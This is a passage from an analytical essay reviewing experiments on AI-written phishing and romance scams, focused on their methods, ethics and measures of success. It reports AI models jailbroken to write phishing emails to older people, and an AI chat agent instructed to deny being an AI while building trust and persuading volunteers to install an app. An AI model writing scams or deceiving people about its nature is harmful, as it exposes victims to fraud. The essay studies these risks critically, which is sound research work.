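Older people are an obvious group to study because they lose so much to fraud. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures cited in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). With help from Reuters journalists, Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to join a "behavioral study on emails", and each received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study.

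Twelve of the 108 participants clicked (11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 18%), or 4.5% of the 268 emails sent. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 as "compromised", although they had only followed a link. One of the 12, a retired physician of 85, said in an interview that he would have lost money in a recent real scam if his bank had not refused the payment.

The experiment shows that AI-written scams can get clicks from some older people, but it doesn't estimate uplift. Nobody received a human-written email or ordinary spam, so the same volunteers might have clicked just as often without AI. The experiment also had no younger group. The university recruits in Heiding's 2024 experiment clicked on 54% of the AI's emails, but the AI tailored those emails to each recipient, so the higher rate doesn't mean older people are harder to fool.

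Heiding and Lermen also report clicks by model. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, OpenAI's got none from 33, and DeepSeek's got none from 40. There were too few clicks to rank the models.

The researchers suggest that their volunteers may have been more cautious than usual because they knew about the study and got several messages within a few days. That is plausible, and members of a computer club may also know more about online fraud than other people their age. But someone who gets three emails has three chances to click, which raises the share of people who click at least once.

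### Attackers who choose their victims

Even a representative sample can mislead, because attackers aren't looking for average people. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that many scammers tell implausible stories about Nigerian fortunes because these put off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay. He reasoned that each reply takes the scammer work, and that most people who reply to a believable story will back out before paying.

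In this invented example, a scammer emails 1,000 people, 50 of whom would eventually pay $500 if they replied.

| Email | Replies | Replies from people who will pay | Profit if each reply costs $100 to pursue | Profit if each reply costs $1 to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 200 | 45 | $2,500 | $22,300 |
| Absurd | 40 | 30 | $11,000 | $14,960 |

In a study that counted replies, the believable email would look five times as good. For a scammer who pays people to handle the replies, the absurd one is more than four times as profitable. If an AI can pursue each reply for a dollar, the believable email is more profitable. Under Herley's argument, the value of a better-written email to a criminal therefore depends on what happens after the reply.

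Attackers can also choose their targets before sending anything. Suppose that 2% of a population would click on 60% of scam emails and everyone else would click on 2%. The average click rate would be about 3%, and a random sample of 100 people would have a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable group. An attacker who used AI to find that group could expect a click rate of 60%. An experiment that assigns an email to each participant at random cannot detect this benefit, because the researchers have already chosen the recipients.

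### What participants agreed to

Researchers can tell participants everything, use a cover story, announce a test without saying when it will happen, or say nothing until afterwards. Full disclosure is ethically the simplest, but people who know they are looking for phishing don't read email as they normally would.

Heiding's team used a cover story in 2024. The recruits knew that researchers would send them emails based on information they had provided, but not that the emails would imitate phishing, that the senders' addresses would be false, or that the researchers would record clicks. The university's ethics board agreed that the deception was necessary, and participants got a full explanation afterwards.

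This cover story may have affected the arms differently. Recruits gave their university and field of study when they signed up, and Heiding and colleagues used these answers to start the AI's research. They say the answers made it easy to identify the right person, even one with a common name. The AI's 88% rate of accurate profiles partly reflects what the volunteers had told the researchers. The experts' single email did not use these answers. A criminal with a company's staff directory would know as much about the targets, but one with only a list of names would not.

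The promise of "targeted" marketing may also have made it seem less strange that an unknown sender knew about a recipient's latest paper. That would have helped the tailored emails more than the others. Or recruits may have recognised the tailored emails as the ones they had signed up for, and clicked because they trusted the university. The experiment can't show how much either reaction mattered.

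At Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment as part of compulsory staff training. A week before the first phishing email, all participants received a message that announced an exercise without giving dates and linked to training materials. Staff were asked to delete suspicious emails and not to click on the links, even if they thought the email was part of the exercise. That instruction probably reduced clicks from people who were just curious about the test. The phishing emails went out over the next two weeks, and staff were notified a week later that the exercise was over.

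The employees in Baillon's experiment learned only afterwards that they had taken part. The ministry's employee council knew about the plan. The researchers recorded whether people typed a password, but not what they typed. The Indiana researchers also ran their study without participants' consent, as did researchers who later tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users.

In the United States, an ethics board can permit research without participants' informed consent under certain conditions. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists them: the research must involve no more than minimal risk, the lack of consent must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study must be impracticable if consent is required. Researchers should also explain the study to participants afterwards whenever possible. Where appropriate, the guidance encourages researchers to ask people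 in advance to agree to being misled, without telling them how. The request itself may put them on guard.

### Thirty complaints

In 2005, Jagatic and colleagues collected information about friendships from social networks, then sent students an email that seemed to come from a friend. The email linked to a website, clearly outside the university's domain, that asked for their university password. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university address. Of the students whose email seemed to come from a friend, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of the control group. The university's login system checked the passwords, so the researchers never had to store them.

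The study involved 1,731 people without their consent. The researchers sent phishing emails to 921 of them and used the addresses of the other 810 as false senders. After the researchers explained the experiment and opened a blog for comments, 30 people (1.7%) complained to the campus support centre and seven asked to leave the study. Most of the 440 blog posts were supportive, but some angry participants wanted the researchers fired, expelled or prosecuted.

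Some people whose email addresses the researchers had spoofed thought they had a virus, and may have changed passwords and installed security software unnecessarily. Others believed the researchers had broken into their email accounts. The experiment took place near the end of the semester, when students were already under stress. Nobody who posted on the blog admitted to being fooled, which suggests that surveys asking people whether they have fallen for phishing miss many victims.

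Heiding and colleagues, by contrast, report no complaints about their 2024 experiment, and several participants thanked them. Consent may explain the difference, but the study was also much smaller. If each of its 101 participants had been as likely to complain as the people at Indiana, the chance of no complaints would still have been about one in six.

Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson, one of the Indiana researchers, questioned whether telling participants about such a study afterwards is always appropriate. In a passage quoted by the internet research centre CAIDA, they argue that a right to know the truth is laudable but not recognised as absolute. The Indiana study gives some support to their doubt, since much of the anger came in the first hours after the explanation. Without it, participants who had deleted the email without a thought might never have known they had been in a study.

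CAIDA calls their position "interesting, but questionable", and there are good reasons to doubt it. Without an explanation, the people who thought they had a virus would have kept believing it, and nobody could have asked to leave the study. A lack of complaints would also mean little if participants didn't know there was anything to complain about.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out four principles for research on information technology that help organise the arguments. Respect for persons is the main reason to ask for consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, which is a reason not to test students or older people merely because they are easy to recruit. Respect for law and the public interest requires researchers to obey the law and be open about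 what they do.

Czybik and colleagues justify the lack of consent at Braunschweig on grounds of beneficence, arguing that their study added little risk because staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway and the researchers checked every tailored one. This argument about harm is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection from respect for persons, because the usual training would not have involved searching the web for information about 4,010 employees and using it to deceive them. The university had no American-style ethics board, a lack that Czybik's team says is common in Europe, but its data protection office, administration and elected staff council all approved the work.

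### Anonymity against the right to withdraw

Employees at Braunschweig could not withdraw from the study, although research participants usually can, even after a study ends. The staff council had insisted that nobody be able to connect a click with a person, so the researchers could not tell which result to delete if an employee asked. A list linking results to employees could have helped a manager punish the careless ones.

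Czybik and colleagues chose anonymity over a right to withdraw, but they say neither right always takes priority and advise other researchers not to treat their choice as a template. The case for anonymity is strongest where participants work for the organisation running the test. University volunteers have less to fear from a researcher who knows that they clicked, so they risk less by giving up anonymity to be able to withdraw. An independent person could also hold the list identifying participants for a short time after the study is explained to them, then destroy it. Participants could withdraw during that time, but a leak could still expose them.

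Anonymity made it harder to compare groups at Braunschweig, where the researchers had no demographic information about participants. Allowing people to withdraw can lower the measured click rate if those who clicked are embarrassed and more likely to leave. If 60 of 500 people clicked and half of those 60 withdrew, the click rate among the remaining participants would be about 6% instead of 12%. At Indiana, only seven of 1,731 people withdrew, too few to change the click rate much.

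### What a warning changes

In 2005 the email security company MailFrontier reported that people correctly identified 83% of phishing emails but only 52% of genuine ones. Someone who called every email a fake would have identified 100% of the phishing. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) argues that MailFrontier's test mainly showed that people become suspicious when they know they are being tested.

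Yet a warning can also make people better at telling phishing from genuine email. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, Mccormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play a role and deal with 50 emails. Only half knew that the study was about phishing. Those who knew took longer over their decisions and handled the phishing emails better. They did so because they were better at telling the two kinds of email apart, not because they were more inclined to call everything phishing.

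These two effects could change a comparison between AI emails and spam in different ways. General suspicion could reduce clicks on every kind of email. Closer inspection should reduce clicks most on emails with visible mistakes, so it may reduce clicks on crude spam more than on a well-written AI email.

Baillon and colleagues measured the effect of prior information outside the laboratory. They divided the ministry's employees into four groups by work unit, to keep close colleagues together. One group received three illustrated guides to phishing over three weeks. Another received a simulated phishing email and, the same day, a message saying it was fake. A third received both, and the fourth received neither. Everyone then got the same phishing email, which claimed their mailbox was full.

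| Before the final email | Gave a password, as a share of all employees | Gave a password, as a share of those who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 68% |
| Illustrated guides | 16% | 64% |
| Simulated phishing | 14% | 58% |
| Both | 13% | 54% |

About a third of the employees who had received nothing clicked on the final email. The rate was 7 percentage points lower among those who got the guides and 9 points lower among those who got the simulated phishing. Prior information can matter a good deal, but so can the content of an email. In the groups that received simulated phishing, about 15% clicked on the simulated email and more than 20% on the final one, even though they had already been through the exercise.

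It is also hard to keep an unwarned group unwarned. After the simulated phishing, one division of the ministry posted a notice about it that all its employees could see, including those who weren't supposed to know about it. The measured effects were larger when the researchers excluded that division.

Warnings may also work partly by making phishing seem common. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock in which attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of participants' emails. People were more likely to miss attacks when they were rarer. The sample was only 33 students, but psychologists have found the same pattern in other searches for rare things. Participants who face many phishing emails in an hour, or who expect a test, may therefore be more alert than people usually are at work. These findings don't show whether rarity helps AI-written emails go unnoticed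 more than it helps ordinary spam.

### A lower bound on what?

Researchers often say that results from warned participants are a lower bound, meaning that the true danger is at least as great as the measured one. Czybik and colleagues argue this about the click rates at Braunschweig, citing Baillon's experiment. In their conclusion, they go further and say that "the impact of personalization" is probably "even greater" elsewhere.

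The claim about click rates is plausible, but Baillon's evidence for it is indirect. The guides at the ministry explained phishing in general and did not announce a test. The simulated phishing may be closer to announcing a test, because it showed employees that their employer sent fake attacks. Baillon's team says the simulation may have worked partly by making people think their employer could see who gave away passwords.

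Even for click rates, a warning is only one of the differences between an experiment and a real attack. Braunschweig's spam filter let every test email through, which would tend to raise clicks as a share of emails sent. A measured rate is a lower bound on the real rate only if the influences that lower it outweigh those that raise it. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz set a stricter standard. They consider an experiment accurate only if researchers can argue that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a real attack.

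The claim about personalisation does not follow from the claim about click rates. Uplift compares two click rates, and warning participants can lower both while making the gap between them look larger, smaller or the same. All rates in this invented example are shares of messages sent.

| Situation | AI, tailored | Generic | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12% | 6% | 6 | 2.0 |
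| Warning removes 3 points from each | 9% | 3% | 6 | 3.0 |
| Warning halves both | 6% | 3% | 3 | 2.0 |
| Warning works best against tailored emails | 5% | 4% | 1 | 1.25 |

If a warning lowers the click rate from 12% to 9% for the AI-written email and from 6% to 3% for the comparison email, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3. This could happen if the same 3% of people would click on either email when unwarned and on neither after a warning. A study of warned employees would then report that AI tripled the click rate, when it only doubles the rate among unwarned people. The study would also underestimate how often unwarned people click on each email.

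Something similar may have happened at Braunschweig, where the ratio of click rates among comparable people was about 1.8 (10.4% against 5.9% of emails delivered). Without the warning, the ratio would have been 1.4 if both rates had been 5 points higher, but still 1.8 if the warning had reduced both by the same proportion.

The warning may have made the generic emails less effective by a wider margin than the tailored ones. Staff who had just received training materials may have easily recognised the human-written generic email, a password-reset notice. In a follow-up survey, recipients rated it less plausible than the other emails, and Czybik's team suggests this was because it resembled earlier training exercises. However, only two of its recipients answered. The training materials could equally have made people suspicious of invitations from strangers, in which case the experiment would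 understate the benefit of tailoring.

Baillon's experiment cannot show how a warning affects uplift, because every employee received the same final email. To find out, researchers would have to warn a random half of the participants, then send AI emails to some people in each half and generic emails to the others. With the click rates in the example, they would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the ratio from 2 to 3. The total, about 12,500 people, is slightly more than Baillon's team had. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether to measure uplift as a ratio or a difference, because in that example the warning raises the ratio by half but leaves the difference at 6 points.

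## What counted as success?

Researchers have measured the success of AI phishing by asking people how convincing a message looks, counting clicks, and counting typed passwords. Outcomes closer to real harm are more informative but harder to measure safely. The choice of measure can also change how the same two emails compare.

### Ratings and intentions

The Brigham Young University study mentioned earlier, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, measured what people said they would do. Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked 41 volunteers about their jobs, hobbies and recent social media posts, and 25 of them returned about a month later for an interview. Each of the 25 received 12 text messages on paper, all written for that person, six by GPT-4 and six by students. They sorted the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would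 click.

This design has advantages over most field experiments. Every target judged messages from both sources, so differences between people could not favour either one. The researchers tested 150 messages from each source, so the comparison did not depend on a single email. They could also use personal details without exposing anyone to a live scam.

The targets said they would click on 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages (28%) and 32 of the students' (21%). The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's. GPT-4's messages ranked an average of 0.17 places higher out of 12. The topic mattered more than the author. Targets said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs but under 20% of those about hobbies or social media posts.

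Some differences between the messages had little to do with persuasive skill. Most student authors (71%) typed a placeholder such as "[URL]" instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced these with shortened links, which ten of the 25 targets said made them wary. But 66% of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, compared with 2% of the students', and all six targets who discussed emojis in this context said they made a message less credible. GPT-4's messages were also about 40% longer. When the researchers accounted for length and topic, GPT-4's estimated lead in the odds of an intended click fell from 43% to 16%, and even the 43% lead could have been due to chance.

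The paper's original abstract describes AI messages as "often perceived as more convincing" than human ones. A later revision concludes that the study shows neither that GPT-4's messages were better than human ones nor that they were equally good. The revision estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 6.7 points would require about 100 targets.

News coverage in September 2026 made much stronger claims. KSL reported that AI messages "fooled people about 28% of the time", although the targets had only sorted pieces of paper. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) said AI "often exceeded" humans in deceptiveness. Both articles also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. The paper's comparison by target gives 72%, counting the 12 of 25 targets with whom GPT-4 did better and the six with whom it tied. If ties also count for the students, who did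 better with the other seven, they matched or outperformed GPT-4 with 13 of the 25 targets, or 52%.

### More detail, same author

KSL also reported that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times as likely to get a click. That figure probably comes from another Brigham Young study, because the text messages did not use information about coworkers. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 American workers for an online survey and asked each for details about their work. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails per person, two at each of four levels of personalisation. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a coworker's name and a shared project.

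Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Across 1,436 ratings, each extra level of personalisation raised the score by about 2.4 points and the odds of an intended click by 28%. The 28% applies to the odds rather than to the share of people. If 20% said they would click at the lowest level, the increase implies that about 34% would say so at the highest.

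GPT-4o wrote all the emails, so the study measures what personal information adds to an AI's email and provides no evidence about whether a person would have written better ones. The comparison involving coworkers is weaker still, because the researchers let GPT-4o choose the supposed sender instead of assigning it at random, and analysed the results by type of sender only afterwards.

The result seems to conflict with the Braunschweig experiment, where people with the longest profiles clicked least. One possible reason is accuracy, since survey participants supplied the facts themselves, while the AI at Braunschweig had to find and condense them. Both the workers and the targets of the text messages said that correct details made a message more believable and that wrong or vague ones made them suspicious.

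Stated intentions miss much of how people handle real email. Participants in both studies read every message carefully, whereas an employee may click between meetings or never open the email. The survey had no option to ignore an email, which is probably the most common response to unwanted ones. People may also be reluctant to admit they would fall for a scam. If these influences affect every kind of message equally, the ratings can still show which kind is most convincing. However, Francia and colleagues did not test whether the intentions in either study predict real clicks.

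### AI against phishing that someone reported

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* uses real phishing emails as its baseline instead of emails written by students. Its researchers had five AI models write nearly 18,000 emails based on people's Instagram posts, then used other AI models to judge them. Depending on the model that wrote them, 78% to almost 100% of the AI-written emails were labelled persuasive, compared with 33% of the real ones. On a sample of 150 AI-written emails, the judges' labels matched those of human annotators 98% of the time. This agreement shows that the AI judges apply the definitions much as people do, but not that emails labelled persuasive get more clicks.

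The real emails came from an industry database of reported phishing. An email that deceives every recipient is less likely to be reported, so the baseline probably contains too many unconvincing emails. The researchers used AI to select spear phishing, defined as targeted and personalised, from 6,000 sampled emails. It selected 66% of them, but the judges found personalisation in only 8.6% of that selection. The study therefore mostly compared tailored AI emails with generic phishing.

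The researchers also showed emails to 70 people, half of whom saw AI-written phishing and half real phishing. On a scale from 1 to 5, average suspicion was 2.75 for the AI emails and 4.44 for the real ones. But the raters were not the intended recipients, and the researchers had removed links and personal identifiers. A rater could see that an email mentioned someone's hobby but not that the person had given it up years ago, so ratings by strangers miss one of the main ways tailoring fails.

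### Who or what clicked?

Clicks measure behaviour rather than opinions, but some come from software. Many organisations use security scanners that open links in incoming emails to check for malware, and a researcher's server may log each visit as a click by the recipient.

Suppose an experiment sends 1,000 AI emails and 1,000 generic ones, and people click the links in 100 of the AI emails and 50 of the generic ones. If a scanner also opens the links in 30 other emails in each group, the server logs 130 clicks for the AI emails and 80 for the generic ones, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6. If the scanner instead checks only suspicious-looking emails and opens the links in 60 other generic ones, the server logs 100 clicks for the AI emails and 110 for the generic ones, so the AI emails appear less effective. Researchers can remove many false clicks by discarding visits from known scanners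 or adding a second link that people cannot see. They can also send the emails to a few unused accounts, where any click must come from software.

Records of who opened an email are even less reliable. They usually depend on a tiny image that loads when someone opens the message, but some mail programs load images automatically and others block them. This is another reason not to divide clicks by emails opened.

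Unread mail causes the opposite problem, because people who never saw an email are counted as having resisted it. In Heiding's 2024 experiment, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward. If the other 41 never read their email and were spread evenly across the arms, the click rate among readers was about 91% for the AI and 20% for the control, compared with 54% and 12% of messages sent. The ratio would stay the same, but the difference would grow from 42 points to about 71. The rates among readers are probably lower than this, since some of the 41 may have read the email and distrusted it, but we can't tell from this experiment how much lower.

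People who click a phishing link out of curiosity risk infecting their computers, but they have not yet given anything away.

### From clicks to passwords

Counting submitted passwords instead of clicks excludes most people who click out of curiosity, and it can change the size of the measured effect. In Baillon's experiment at the Dutch ministry, the guides and simulated phishing together reduced the share of employees who clicked by about a quarter, from 32% to 24%, and the share who gave a password by about 40%. A study that counted only clicks would have missed much of the benefit, and a comparison of AI emails with other phishing could misjudge the difference for the same reason.

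Even a typed password may be fake. A ministry employee who entered nonsense to see what happened would have counted as a victim, but the Indiana researchers counted only valid passwords.

A large analysis by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations, also found that clicking and password entry can change at different speeds. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. According to Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the company sent that many to 1,288 organisations, but its findings come from the 648 with a full year of data, which had 123,692 users. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the analysis of changes over the year used 354,962 simulations, about 14% of the 2.47 million.

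Clicks and leaked passwords both peaked around the sixth month. By the twelfth, clicks had fallen by 27% and leaks by 41%, so leaks per click had fallen by about a fifth. Reports of suspicious emails also fell by 19%. Pistachio emphasises that users were by then reporting emails almost twice as often as they clicked on them, but that ratio had improved since the sixth month only because clicks fell faster than reports.

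It is hard to tell how much of this was learning. The groups measured at each stage overlapped but were not the same, and users received an average of 3.5 simulations at the six-month stage but 2.8 at the twelve-month stage. If the rates are shares of users rather than emails, receiving a fifth fewer simulations could explain much of the fall in all three rates.

Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) warns that technical staff are not automatically safe, because 30% of technology developers clicked at least once during the year. That figure also depends on the number of tests. Someone with a 3% chance of clicking on any one email has a 31% chance of clicking at least once in 12 emails. The report's figures for other departments, from 26% in design to 41% in construction, are also cumulative, so none of them can be compared with the click rate for a single email. Pistachio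 did not compare AI with human authors, and its recommendation to adapt the difficulty of tests to each user matches the product it sells.

### Reports, and the people they protect

An employee who reports a phishing email instead of just deleting it may protect everyone else at the company. In 2022 Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun published a 15-month experiment in which more than 14,000 employees of one company could report suspicious emails with a button in their mail program. They found that the reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the workload was acceptable and that employees kept reporting over the long term.

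Reports can make the difference between two emails much larger than the difference in clicks. In this invented example, each email goes to 1,000 people, who respond in random order. The security team deletes all remaining copies after the tenth report.

| Email | Clicks if nobody intervenes | Reports if nobody intervenes | Expected clicks before the tenth report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 20 | 180 | About 1 |
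| AI | 50 | 50 | About 10 |

The AI email gets 2.5 times as many clicks if nobody intervenes, but about nine times as many if the security team acts on reports. The expected number of clicks before a given report is roughly proportional to clicks divided by reports, so an email that arouses less suspicion raises that number both by getting more clicks and by getting fewer reports.

In IBM's test, the human email got more clicks and fewer reports than the AI's, so the same calculation widens its lead from 27% in clicks to 44% in clicks per report. In *Engineered Persuasion*, people who did not intend to click were less likely to report the more personalised emails and more likely to delete them. If people behave that way at work, click rates understate what attackers gain from personalising emails.

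Reporting rates are also biased, because they depend on how easy reporting is and whether the employer encourages it. A rate can be high because staff report nearly everything, including genuine mail.

### Loss

Financial loss is the most important outcome of fraud. Since researchers cannot cause it, some measure a harmless substitute, such as compliance with a request to install an app in the romance-scam study that Gaetano describes. Police and bank records document real losses, but victims often do not report them, and the records seldom show whether the scammer used AI.

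Rare outcomes also require larger experiments. If 40% of people click on one email and 20% click on another, a study needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in 20 of those who click then loses money, the rates of loss are 2% and 1%, and the study needs about 2,300 people per group for the same chance of detecting the difference. Measuring whether people enter a password, or take another late step before losing money, is often a reasonable compromise.

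### Telling phishing from genuine mail

Every outcome described so far can improve for a bad reason. People who distrust all email rarely fall for phishing, but they also ignore real emails from their bank and their boss. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes or no.

For phishing, the hit rate is the share of phishing emails that people treat as phishing, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails that they treat the same way. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, or the ability to tell the emails apart, is:

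d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion, or the general tendency, is:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell phishing from genuine mail. A negative c means that they lean towards treating emails as phishing, and a positive c towards trusting them. MailFrontier's test had a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 48%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.45, so people could partly tell the two apart but were strongly inclined to suspect any email.

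In the next example, also invented, two departments each click on 20% of the phishing emails they read.

| Department | Phishing avoided | Genuine mail avoided | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Sales | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

The accounts and sales departments would get the same score on a phishing test, but the accounts staff recognise phishing, while the sales staff avoid most links of any kind. The sales staff could hardly keep this up if their work depended on answering customers. If the sales staff became as trusting as the accounts staff without getting better at recognising phishing, they would click on about 47% of phishing emails.

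The theory can also help estimate what would have happened if participants hadn't been warned. At Braunschweig, comparable people clicked on 10.4% of the AI-tailored emails delivered to them and 5.9% of the generic ones. Suppose the warning made staff more suspicious but no better at telling phishing from genuine emails, and that without it they would have clicked on 12% of the generic emails. The theory then predicts that they would have clicked on about 19% of the tailored ones. The ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.6, while the difference would rise from 4.5 points to about 7. This prediction is rough because it treats every unread email as one that the recipient recognised as phishing.

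If the recipients of both kinds of phishing are equally suspicious, their false-alarm rates are the same and cancel out, so that calculation does not need them. Without genuine emails, though, researchers cannot check whether this is true. They also cannot tell whether a warning improved people's judgement or only made them avoid more mail.

In 2016 Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis used these measures in two online experiments in which people judged both phishing and genuine emails. Participants behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they had limited ability to tell the emails apart. They also performed differently when deciding whether an email was phishing than when deciding what to do with it, so the two questions are not interchangeable.

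*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* is one of the few AI comparisons that included genuine emails. On average, people who saw AI phishing rated the genuine emails 3.11 for suspicion, and those who saw real phishing rated them 2.83. The difference was not statistically significant, which is some evidence that the low suspicion score for AI phishing, 2.75, did not come from a more trusting group of raters.

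The AI emails even seemed slightly less suspicious than the genuine ones, but that may be because the genuine ones came from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An internal message about a stranger's work two decades ago can easily look odd. Good controls should be emails that the participants could plausibly receive, with the same kinds of request as the phishing emails, such as a real survey or invitation.

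Researchers could do this in a workplace by sending such an email and recording who clicks the link and who reports the email. Clicks would be hard to interpret, since many people ignore genuine surveys when they are busy. Reports would be more informative, since few people report an email as phishing just because it is dull.

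## What changes when the attack is a conversation?

Most of the experiments described so far test a single message, but many of the costliest frauds are conversations. Phishing and spoofing were among the most frequent complaints to the FBI in 2025, but investment fraud caused the largest losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) lists losses of $8.6 billion to investment schemes, $2.1 billion to fake customer and technical support, and more than $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.

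People rarely send their savings to a stranger because of one message. The scammer first has to answer their questions and doubts. In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform that shows invented profits. A telephone scammer has only minutes, but can respond to each objection immediately.

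A single-email test measures only the first step of such a fraud. It can't show whether the attacker remembers what the target said last week, recovers from a mistake or keeps the target interested. Small differences in how well attackers keep targets interested also compound over time. If one scammer loses 5% of the remaining targets each day and another loses 3%, they still have 70% and 81% after a week, but only 5% and 16% after 60 days. The second scammer then has about three and a half times as many people left to defraud.

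### Seven days with two partners

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), the romance-scam study mentioned earlier, is the most direct test of AI in this kind of fraud. It divides romance-baiting into three stages: the hook (first contact), the line (building trust) and the sinker (taking the money). The experiment simulated the second stage.

The researchers enrolled 32 volunteers from an Indian university and its networks, of whom 22 finished. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent told to deny being an AI. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries. Both partners followed week-long agendas drawn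 from scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants then rated their trust in each partner, giving the AI an average of 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31, according to the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). The difference has a p-value of 0.007, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 points. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection. It was less certain on reliability (p = 0.08), which covers whether someone keeps promises and may matter more when that person offers to invest your money.

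People also complied more often with the AI's request to install an app (46%) than with the human's (18%).

Greenberg reports that only one participant had concluded on their own that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, a result that guessing would almost never produce. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The participants had probably noticed odd details and explained them away. They had rated both partners before the reveal, so it could not have affected the trust scores.

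### Which way the design pushes

As in the Brigham Young text-message study, every participant judged both the human and the AI, so differences between participants could not favour either one. But the two also differed in ways other than being human or AI.

The human partners were recruits from the first author's university with six hours of training over two days. Greenberg calls the human texter an expert in romance scams, but the paper does not support that. Gressel and colleagues say that their recruits lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people forced to scam, so they probably performed worse than a real syndicate would. If so, the AI's lead would be smaller against experienced scammers. Gressel and colleagues also don't report how many human partners there were. If there were only two or three, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the human score considerably.

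The requests differed too. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app that its character had helped to improve and had mentioned working on two days before. Some people may try a friend's project as a favour even if they have no use for it, and others may not play puzzle games, so the difference probably helped the AI, though nobody knows by how much. The researchers told Greenberg that they needed different requests because identical ones would have made participants suspicious. That justifies using two apps, but the researchers could have swapped which app the AI and the human recommended for a random half of the participants.

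Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which Gressel and colleagues take as a sign of greater interest. They say the AI received nearly twice as many messages as the human, but those shares imply 2.3 to 4 times as many. The AI was built to keep conversations going. It replied within minutes and often messaged again after a long silence, so the extra messages may reflect more prompting as well as more interest. Constant availability helps a scammer, but it is not the same as skill at winning trust.

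Chatting with both partners over the same period may have widened the gap further. Time spent chatting with the AI leaves less for the human, and a fairly attentive person can seem cold compared with an AI that always answers. Victims of real scams don't usually make that comparison.

The daily minimum of 15 minutes probably raised participants' trust in both partners, since real targets can stop replying whenever they like. It may have helped the human partner more, by continuing some conversations that would otherwise have ended. Gressel and colleagues reply that participants often chatted for longer than required, but acknowledge that the rule prevents them from concluding anything about the early days of a scam, when many targets drop out.

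Other instructions affected how participants responded to the final request. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which would raise compliance because it gave participants a good reason to think an app from either one was safe. But the study's rules banned participants from sending or requesting links, and the AI's request included one, which might lower compliance. The 46% rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people would install an app for a stranger. The researchers say that installing an app involves much lower stakes than investing money, and that the rate does not predict financial loss.

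Finally, ten of the 32 participants (31%) withdrew. This could not make the two arms differ, because anyone who left was missing from both. But the people who stayed may have enjoyed chatting with strangers more than those who left. The paper says the withdrawals had nothing to do with the study, and elsewhere attributes them to lack of time or interest, but loss of interest could easily depend on the chat partners. If all ten would have refused both requests, the compliance rates among everyone enrolled would be about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human, and the gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to 19. In the very unlikely case that all ten would have obeyed only the human, the result would reverse, with 14 people complying with the human and 10 with the AI.

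### Ten people against four

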